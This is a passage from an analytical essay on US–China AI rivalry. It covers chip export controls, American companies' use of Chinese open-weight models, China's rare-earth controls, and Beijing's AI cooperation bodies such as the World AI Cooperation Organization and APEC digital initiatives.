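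In October the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had estimated that remote access could supply about a third of China's AI computing by the end of 2027. Nvidia told AP that it was no longer shipping the H200 to China, so a second source of advanced chips had closed at about the same time.

Zhang wrote that separating supply chains would make each generation of technology slower to develop. Tencent's schedule is a good example, though the delay fell on the country being shut out. AP published Lau's remarks five days before the commentary, which instead cited AP's June report.

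Lau also gave a reason for Zhang's optimism, saying that all Chinese companies would have to rely on domestic chips in the longer run and that the domestic chip industry was progressing very fast. DeepSeek had adapted its V4 model to Huawei's Ascend chips in April. Alibaba's revenue from AI cloud and computing services rose 53% in the July to September quarter, to nearly 61 billion yuan (about $9 billion), so the controls had not stopped Chinese AI from growing.

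The controls therefore seem to slow China now but also to encourage competitors who may make the controls less useful later. If Chinese chipmakers need ten years to catch up, Washington may think the delay is worth the lost market, but if they need only two, it has given up the market for very little. Zhang reports the growth of Chinese chipmakers but leaves out the present shortage, as though it were settled that they will catch up quickly.

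### American companies and Chinese open models

The commentary left out stronger evidence for Zhang's claim that AI depends on open collaboration. On 20 November, four days before the commentary appeared, the Republican chairmen of two House committees released a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Developers of these models publish the numerical weights that determine how the models work, so anyone can download, adapt and run them.

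The House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), which announces the chairmen's findings, is critical of China. But the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) copy of the report states that Chinese models "are already widely used across the American economy". It attributes their popularity to low cost, easy customization and performance close to the best available, and adds that the United States has no open-weight alternative at the price and quality companies want.

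IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) describes how two companies use Chinese models. Airbnb runs customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. One supports an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarizes roughly 250,000 customer support cases and calls a day. The delivery company DoorDash had tried models from at least six Chinese developers and had deployed 25 model families that each cost $5,000 or more to run. It estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six months. Smalley's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026) gives a third example, Anysphere, which owns the coding platform Cursor.

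Three companies are too few to show how common companies' use of Chinese models is. The committees admit that much of the use is hard to track, partly because it involves few payments. Airbnb and DoorDash said they had paid the Chinese developers nothing. The chairmen also wanted Congress to act, which gave them a motive to stress how widely the models had spread. They had less reason to exaggerate the models' quality, so their explanation of why companies chose them is fairly convincing.

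Zhang's picture of North American algorithms and East Asian manufacturing looks dated, because the report describes American companies building on Chinese algorithms. The report also claims that much of China's apparent progress "rests on capabilities extracted from American models". If that is right, the industry is even more entangled than Zhang suggests, but Chinese developers owe more to American work than is acknowledged in the commentary.

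The chairmen draw the opposite conclusion from the same facts. They compare the models to equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small American phone carriers kept buying it because it was affordable and it worked. Congress later had to spend billions of dollars removing it. The committees regard the release of open models as a deliberate Chinese strategy to make other countries dependent, and believe the strategy has reached the stage of making money.

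The comparison with Huawei is useful but imperfect, because a phone carrier had to remove physical equipment, while DoorDash would have to replace and test software. China could withhold future versions of a model, but a downloaded copy would keep working, so China could not switch off Airbnb's assistant the way it could stop a shipment of dysprosium. The committees acknowledge that running a model on American servers greatly reduces the risk of sending user data directly to China, but they also worry about other risks, including behavior in the models that ordinary tests might miss.

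In *The Asymmetric Fracture of Global AI* (2026), published by the Chinese business outlet Caixin Global, Alicia García-Herrero argues that governments can separate hardware supply chains, but that software crosses borders too easily for a complete split. Her account fits most of the evidence and is a better description than Zhang's or the chairmen's. Washington has kept ASML's best machines out of China for years, but it did not stop DoorDash from downloading Chinese models. Zhang's claim that politics cannot easily divide the AI industry is therefore well supported for open software and much weaker for chips.

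Politics can also affect software. Smalley reports that the chairmen want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. If they succeed, a company with government customers might stop using the models altogether, because running two systems would cost more.

### China's export controls on minerals

The commentary's most important omission is that China also restricts exports. In 2023, Beijing imposed export controls on gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips. Elcano cites these controls as proof that China can also use its dominance in minerals to apply pressure.

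The controls on rare earths came later and went further. In April 2025 China began requiring licenses to export seven medium and heavy rare earths, and magnets made with them, to any country. In October it announced license requirements for five more and extended its rules to some foreign-made goods containing even small amounts of Chinese rare earths. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, compared the October measures to a bazooka pointed at other countries' supply chains.

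That extension closely resembles the American Foreign Direct Product Rule. Each government claimed authority over sales by companies in third countries when the product contained or relied on something from that government's own country. A South Korean manufacturer could in principle have needed permission from both.

Byrappa, Buzna and Kovats (2026), in a paper for a Hungarian institute, argue that Pax Silica is best understood as a response to China's growing dominance. They trace that dominance to six decades of state strategy and note that Xi called rare earths "an important strategic resource" in 2019. In 2024 China accounted for 69.2% of the world's rare earth mine production, not counting undocumented extraction, and the United States for 11.5%, or about 45,000 metric tons. A senior US official gave much the same reason for Pax Silica in July, telling Seth (2026), in *Can the US and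 its allies break China’s grip on rare earths*, that cutting dependence on China would take a strategy for the whole supply chain.

Beijing's defenders can point out that Washington acted first, by restricting sales of advanced chips to China in 2022. Fortune (2025) describes China's controls on rare earths as a response. Retaliation is a reasonable explanation for the timing, and it makes the American complaint about economic coercion look one-sided. But Japanese and Indian manufacturers also needed licenses, so their governments could conclude that China might cut off their minerals because of a dispute with another country. That risk is a good reason to look for another supplier, even for a government that does not want to exclude China.

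The October measures were not in force when Pax Silica began. After Trump and Xi met in South Korea at the end of October, Beijing suspended them for a year but kept the licenses it had introduced in April. The suspension was due to run out on 10 November 2026, five days before the San Francisco Declaration, and it is unclear whether Beijing extended it.

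## Beijing's own AI cooperation initiatives as the alternative

In the 24 November commentary, Zhang presents China as a country that practices open cooperation. Zhang supports this with only part of one sentence, which mentions the Global AI Governance Initiative and "inclusive" cooperation in digital industries. By then Beijing could have cited much more, including an international organization with 29 founding members.

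### The Global AI Governance Initiative

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, at a Beijing forum for countries in the Belt and Road Initiative, China's overseas infrastructure program. The United States had tightened its export controls on advanced chips the day before. The AI initiative is a short statement of principles in which China calls on governments to put people first, test AI systems according to their risk and give developing countries a larger say.

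One passage, written two years before Pax Silica, could almost be a reply to it. In it, China opposes "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" to hold back other countries' AI, and objects to disrupting the AI supply chain through monopolies and coercion. Mao Ning used nearly the same wording on 16 November 2026. She was restating a position from 2023, so her answer is weak evidence that the ministry had studied the San Francisco Declaration.

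The initiative has no members, budget or staff, and it binds no one, including China. The Elcano Royal Institute described the founding Pax Silica Declaration as "a declaration of intent", which would describe the Chinese initiative equally well. Zhang cites Elcano's judgment to show that the American text is weak, but a few paragraphs later cites the Chinese text as evidence of openness.

In 2023, China also supported holding discussions within the United Nations framework about setting up an international institution to govern AI, but the institution it eventually founded is outside the UN.

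### Capacity-building at the United Nations

On 1 July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding resolution, proposed by China, on AI capacity-building, which means helping countries acquire the skills, equipment and institutions to use AI. More than 140 countries co-sponsored it, including the United States. China had co-sponsored a non-binding American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI a few months earlier.

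That September, Foreign Minister Wang Yi presented an action plan that promised ten training programs by the end of 2025, mainly for developing countries. In December, China and Zambia set up a "group of friends" at the UN, an informal group of diplomats who meet to discuss a shared interest.

Training is the most practical part of this. A health ministry with nobody who can judge an AI system may buy a bad one, and a few trained officials could prevent that. But they would still need computers and electricity to run a good one, and the resolution does not oblige anyone to provide them. The number of courses is a poor measure of success because it doesn't show what participants did after they went home.

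Beijing still says the UN should come first. On 15 September 2026, Guo Jiakun told reporters that China supported the UN as the "main channel" for governing AI. According to Xinhua, he said that countries or companies could hardly find an effective solution alone. He also mentioned that Chinese agencies had just published a third version of their AI safety framework, with an updated classification of risks.

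### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025 at an annual AI conference in Shanghai. Xi promoted it that autumn at the APEC summit in South Korea. Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Wang Yi signed for China. The other founders include Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Russia.

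The agreement provides for an independent intergovernmental organization, based in Shanghai, to promote international cooperation and make AI "beneficial, safe and fair". The organization will uphold the purposes of the UN Charter but is not part of the UN. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing, which gave the new body some standing.

An independent organization has advantages for Beijing. A UN agency would have needed support from many governments that distrust China, and Washington could have tried to block it. China could start the independent organization with whoever was willing, and as the host it will probably have more influence over the staff and the agenda. But these advantages make it harder to describe the organization as an extension of China's support for the UN.

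The Chinese-led organization is a more serious legal undertaking than Pax Silica, which has only a declaration and no secretariat. An agreement to establish an international organization is normally a treaty, which binds its members once enough of them have ratified it. It is unclear how much the organization will require of its members, because Xinhua's announcement describes aims and principles but gives no budget, voting rules or conditions for later members. It is also unclear whether the agreement had entered into force by early December, or whether the organization had started any projects.

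Suppose Laos wanted an AI assistant that could advise farmers in the Lao language. It would need text to train on, engineers to adapt a model and a data center to run it. The new organization might arrange for a Chinese company to help with all three. But the terms Xinhua reports do not entitle Laos to that help, and a Chinese company could offer it without the organization.

Outside observers have paid more attention to the organization's political role than to its services. García-Herrero describes it as aimed at the Global South, and thinks neither it nor Pax Silica is a settled bloc yet. In *ASEAN can still hedge between America and China on AI*, Wong, Babic and Ilovski (2026) go further and call the two initiatives "competing world orders". That seems premature for an organization that was less than two months old when they wrote.

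### APEC in Shenzhen

APEC has 21 member economies, including China, the United States and Taiwan (as Chinese Taipei). It makes decisions by consensus, and its commitments are not binding. China chaired it in 2026 and used the position to promote digital cooperation.

China Youth Daily's *亚太数字合作即将迎来“深圳时刻”* (2026; roughly, "Asia-Pacific digital cooperation is about to have its 'Shenzhen moment'") describes how the agenda developed over the year. In May, trade ministers met in Suzhou and agreed to work on recognizing each other's electronic trade documents. In July, ministers in Chengdu extended the discussion to digital infrastructure, AI applications, skills and open-source innovation. The leaders' meeting in Shenzhen was supposed to turn these agreements into political commitments.

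A separate AI forum in Chengdu on 24 July also issued a statement. Cui (2026), in *《APEC人工智能高级别论坛关于促进亚太地区人工智能发展的声明》发布* (roughly, "APEC high-level AI forum issues statement on promoting AI development in the Asia-Pacific"), reports that the statement encourages members to support open-source models with strong safeguards, while respecting security, data protection and intellectual property. It also encourages them to exchange good practice on AI infrastructure that is "trusted", secure and resilient, which is much the same vocabulary American officials use for Pax Silica.

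China announced at the forum that it would set up a center in Qianhai, a business district of Shenzhen, to promote cooperation on moving data across borders. According to Cui, the center will study policy, help align different economies' rules and provide services to companies. The words "China Center" in its name suggest that it will be a Chinese institution serving APEC rather than one that APEC members run together.

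Companies in Shenzhen can already use a platform that checks documents such as credit reports for lenders in Hong Kong. The user sends the document across the border, and the platform compares its hash, a short code calculated from the contents. If someone has changed a figure, the codes won't match, so the platform can confirm that the document is genuine without itself sending the data abroad. China Youth Daily reports that the platform has handled more than 2,300 transactions and helped smaller mainland companies raise over HK$260 million in Hong Kong. But it connects two places under Chinese sovereignty, so it doesn't show that 21 economies could agree on similar rules.

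On 19 November, APEC leaders adopted a statement on using digital and emerging technologies for jobs and prosperity, which Xinhua's *APEC Statement on Harnessing Digital and Emerging Technologies for Employment and Prosperity* (2026) announced the next day. They also issued a general document about building an Asia-Pacific community, which Xinhua published as *2026年亚太经合组织领导人深圳展望* (2026) (roughly, "2026 APEC Leaders' Shenzhen Outlook").

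China announced four cooperation bodies in Shenzhen, but they may not all be new. The one for cross-border data flows may well be the Qianhai center from July. It is unclear whether other economies will help run or pay for the four bodies.

Before the summit, Jiang Zhenlong, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, told China Youth Daily that the first practical result would probably be mutual recognition of electronic invoices and bills of lading, which give the holder a claim to a ship's cargo. Exporters could then send foreign buyers files instead of paper documents, which would save many companies money but has little to do with AI. On AI, Jiang thought training in digital skills suited APEC better than sharing computing power or agreeing on standards.

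The newspaper also begins its article by admitting that many of the region's plans for digital cooperation have long existed only on paper, because its economies have different goals and regulations. Chinese commentators make much the same criticism of Pax Silica.

| Initiative | Who belongs | Legal force | Results by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global AI Governance Initiative, 2023 | No membership | None | Principles that officials still repeat |
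| UN capacity-building, since 2024 | Open to UN members | The resolution is not binding | A resolution, an action plan and a group of friends |
| World AI Cooperation Organization, 2026 | 29 founders | A treaty, if ratified | A signed agreement |
| APEC digital cooperation, 2026 | 21 economies; membership of the new bodies is unclear | Not binding | Statements and announced bodies |

### What the newspaper left out

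Science and Technology Daily used very little of this in November, and Mao mentioned none of it in her answer of 16 November.

The omission of the World AI Cooperation Organization is all the more surprising because Zhong Yan had already cited it in arguing against Washington in August, on the website of the Communist Party's theoretical journal, Qiushi. Zhong called for the organization and the UN to play an important role in governing AI, bring in more developing countries, coordinate technical standards and stop a few countries or companies from controlling those standards.

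Zhang may have left the organization out because it would have complicated the argument. After criticizing ten governments for forming a camp, Zhang would have had to explain why the 29 governments that joined a Chinese-led body had not formed one too. The friendlier mood after Xi's meeting with Trump could be another reason, or Zhang may have run out of space in a short column.

These explanations are weaker for APEC, whose members include the United States and four other signatories of the San Francisco Declaration (Australia, Japan, Singapore and South Korea). Half of the supposed camp had therefore been China's guests at the Shenzhen summit, which had ended only five days earlier, and had adopted a statement on technology with it. That was the best recent example of the cooperation Zhang was praising. The newspaper knew about the AI program, since Cui had covered the Chengdu forum for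 it in July.

### Zhao Minghao's column

On 2 December, The Paper published a column on technology and industry diplomacy by Zhao Minghao, deputy director of the Center for American Studies at Fudan University. The column ends with advice to Beijing.

Zhao takes Pax Silica much more seriously than Zhang does. He agrees that the founding declaration is not binding, but he thinks the initiative's looseness makes it flexible, and he also considers the American programs around it. He writes that the US government put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund in March and hopes to attract far more from investors such as SoftBank in Japan, Temasek in Singapore and Mubadala in Abu Dhabi. Several American agencies are working with a World Bank fund to help developing countries pay for American AI systems. The White House also plans a "Tech Corps", modeled on the Peace Corps, to send volunteers with technical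 skills to countries that buy these systems.

Zhao concludes that Washington is moving from defense to offense, using Pax Silica to make other countries dependent on American technology. If he is right, Zhang was wrong to judge the initiative mainly by a weak founding text.

Zhao's account also complicates Zhong Yan's complaint that Pax Silica offered developing countries no dedicated funding. The export finance he describes is formally separate from Pax Silica and helps countries buy American products, so Zhong could say it isn't real assistance. But a government that needs a loan for a data center may not care much whether it comes through Pax Silica or another American program.

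Zhao's advice takes up only the last sentence of the column's main text. He writes that China, facing American competition, needs to use the World AI Cooperation Organization and other platforms to narrow the digital divide and promote *zhineng pingquan*, roughly "equal rights to the benefits of AI". He thinks China is well placed because of its open models, its ability to manufacture smart equipment and its many practical uses for AI. He does not suggest a budget, a first project or anything the organization could offer that a Chinese company could not.

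This is one scholar's recommendation and does not show that the government plans to use the organization this way. The official description is about benefits for all humanity and does not mention the United States. Zhao's column shows that at least one influential Chinese specialist sees the organization as a tool of competition, as American officials do.

### The CSIS report on middle powers

Zhang's main evidence that other countries don't want to choose is the September CSIS report on middle powers that take part in several AI organizations without picking a side. Neither version of the commentary gives the report's title or author, and the report is hard to trace from the details given. So it is unclear whether CSIS thought these countries were satisfied with both sides or, much less encouragingly for Beijing, were only keeping their options open while they could.

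Even if the summary is accurate, it supports a narrower claim than Zhang needs. Zhang and the English version both describe the report as being about AI governance. A government can join several governance forums with little money or staff time, but choosing a supplier for a national data center is harder to reverse. The San Francisco Declaration is mostly about choices like that one, so a finding about governance can't show that it will fail.

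The report may also undermine Zhang's warning that a few countries could turn participation in AI governance into a privilege they grant to others. If middle powers are joining everything, nobody has managed to do that yet.

*Beyond the U.S.-China Binary*, a later CSIS analysis (Dhanani, 2026), gives Zhang's general point better support. It argues that countries in the Global South are gaining new choices as China, India and the Gulf states offer them more technology, which makes it harder for the United States to lead. India and two Gulf states, Qatar and the UAE, signed the San Francisco Declaration, so what Zhang calls a camp includes countries from places that Dhanani treats as alternatives to the United States.

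Other experts were less sure that countries could keep avoiding a choice. AsiaOne's *As the US and China form AI blocs, countries are increasingly torn* (2026) reported in late October that they thought the period when countries could choose freely between the two powers might be ending.

### Countries in both camps

By August, Kazakhstan was the only country known to belong to both Pax Silica and the World AI Cooperation Organization. The two groups have more than 50 members between them, so this small overlap is hard to reconcile with the idea that countries are joining every such group. None of the ten signatories of the San Francisco Declaration is known to have joined the Chinese-led organization.

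The overlap is larger if APEC counts as part of China's effort, although China only chaired it for the year. In June, Sputnik listed the governments that had joined Pax Silica or were about to, and seven of them also belong to APEC.

| Countries | American-led initiative | Initiative China leads or chaired |
|---|---|---|
| Kazakhstan | Pax Silica | World AI Cooperation Organization (founder) |
| Australia, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United States | Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration | APEC digital cooperation |
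| Chile, the Philippines | Pax Silica | APEC digital cooperation |

Associated Press' *Everyone is hedging* (2026) describes Kazakhstan as benefiting from American and Chinese investment but in a "very precarious spot", and argues that the rivalry gives such "swing countries" power. Kazakhstan has minerals that Washington wants and a long border with China, so each side has a reason to make it a good offer. But its position depends on neither side insisting that it choose between them, and the State Department's draft letter of August would have insisted on a choice.

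Larger middle powers have not made much use of their freedom either. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* notes that Japan, South Korea and the EU joined Pax Silica even though suspicion of the United States was growing quickly. It explains that middle powers still align by default with frameworks convened by Washington when they have not built their own. On this view, they joined more for lack of alternatives than out of enthusiasm. Beijing could take some comfort from that, but the same governments did not treat its own organization as an alternative.

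### How open the Chinese initiatives are

Beijing has so far been more open than Washington to members belonging to other groups. There is no sign that it has asked members of the World AI Cooperation Organization to stay out of Pax Silica, and it accepted Kazakhstan as a founder a few weeks after Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica. State Department officials, by contrast, at least considered demanding exclusivity.

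China also had less reason to make such a demand. It wanted members for its new organization, and a country that belonged to both would give Beijing a friend inside the American group. The test would come if a member used Chinese technology and then adopted, for example, American rules that kept Chinese companies out of its ports.

The rules for joining are harder to compare. Pax Silica has not published a way to apply, so Washington presumably decides who joins. The World AI Cooperation Organization's founding agreement presumably sets admission rules, but Xinhua's announcement does not include them. APEC, the most diverse of the groups, is also the most closed. It has admitted no new members since 1998, although India has wanted to join for decades.

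Critics remain wary of China's organization despite its formal openness. Stanciuc reported that the anonymous American official quoted in August called it an initiative designed to advance "a competing vision for AI". That description is fair, since Zhao recommends using the organization to compete, but it is not improper to have a competing vision, and Washington has one too.

The Geneva Graduate Institute's *The Politics of Inevitability* criticizes both governments. It describes American access as conditional on political alignment, on terms set by Washington, and China's approach as using the language of inclusion to court the Global South. It argues that for a state with few experts and little money, both offers raise the question of whose system the state will legitimize by joining. Choosing between the blocs can then seem like a small country's only option.

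This criticism is a better answer to Zhang than the official's because it doesn't depend on distrusting China. Even a generous Chinese program could steer a poor country toward Chinese standards. If Laos trained its engineers on Chinese models and stored its data in formats that suited them, switching later would be expensive, even without any threat from Beijing.

Beijing replies that countries choose for themselves. Lin Jian said in August that each could pick partners to suit its own conditions, and Guo said in September that a global framework needed every country's participation. These answers address coercion, which was the issue in August, but not the slower influence that comes from dependence. In June, a Chinese academic had advised Beijing to make its products "indispensable" to middle powers, so the worry about dependence has some basis beyond American claims.

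### Reliable access

Washington provided the best argument for China's alternative on 12 June 2026, when the US Commerce Department used export controls to force the American company Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced AI models until 1 July. Lawfare recounts the episode in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), and adds that OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Officially, Washington had only a voluntary framework for seeing powerful models before their release.

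The second Pax Silica summit, on 25 and 26 June, fell within those 19 days. Governments were joining an initiative whose members promise to try to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology, while the host government was keeping two of the leading American models off the market.

Nineteen days is not long, and the order does not seem to have been aimed at partner governments. But a hospital in Seoul that had built a system on one of the models would have had to switch to a weaker one without knowing for how long. It would also have learned that an American official could interrupt its service for reasons unrelated to South Korea. Zhang's commentary doesn't mention the episode, which would have supported its argument for "stable and predictable" technology better than anything in the text.

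China's open-weight models are safer in this respect, since downloaded copies keep working. García-Herrero notes that a leading American developer briefly cut off access to its systems in 2026, apparently referring to the same episode, but argues that such measures cannot contain AI capabilities once open models are in circulation.

This advantage comes from the way Chinese companies publish their models, not from Beijing's diplomatic initiatives, and nothing in the announced aims of the World AI Cooperation Organization guarantees that it will last. In August, Beijing was reportedly considering limits on foreign access to China's best models, and it has restricted mineral exports before. A foreign government could guard against future limits by keeping copies of the current models, but they would gradually become outdated. It would also need advanced chips to run them, and outside China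 those still come mostly from Nvidia, whose exports Washington controls.
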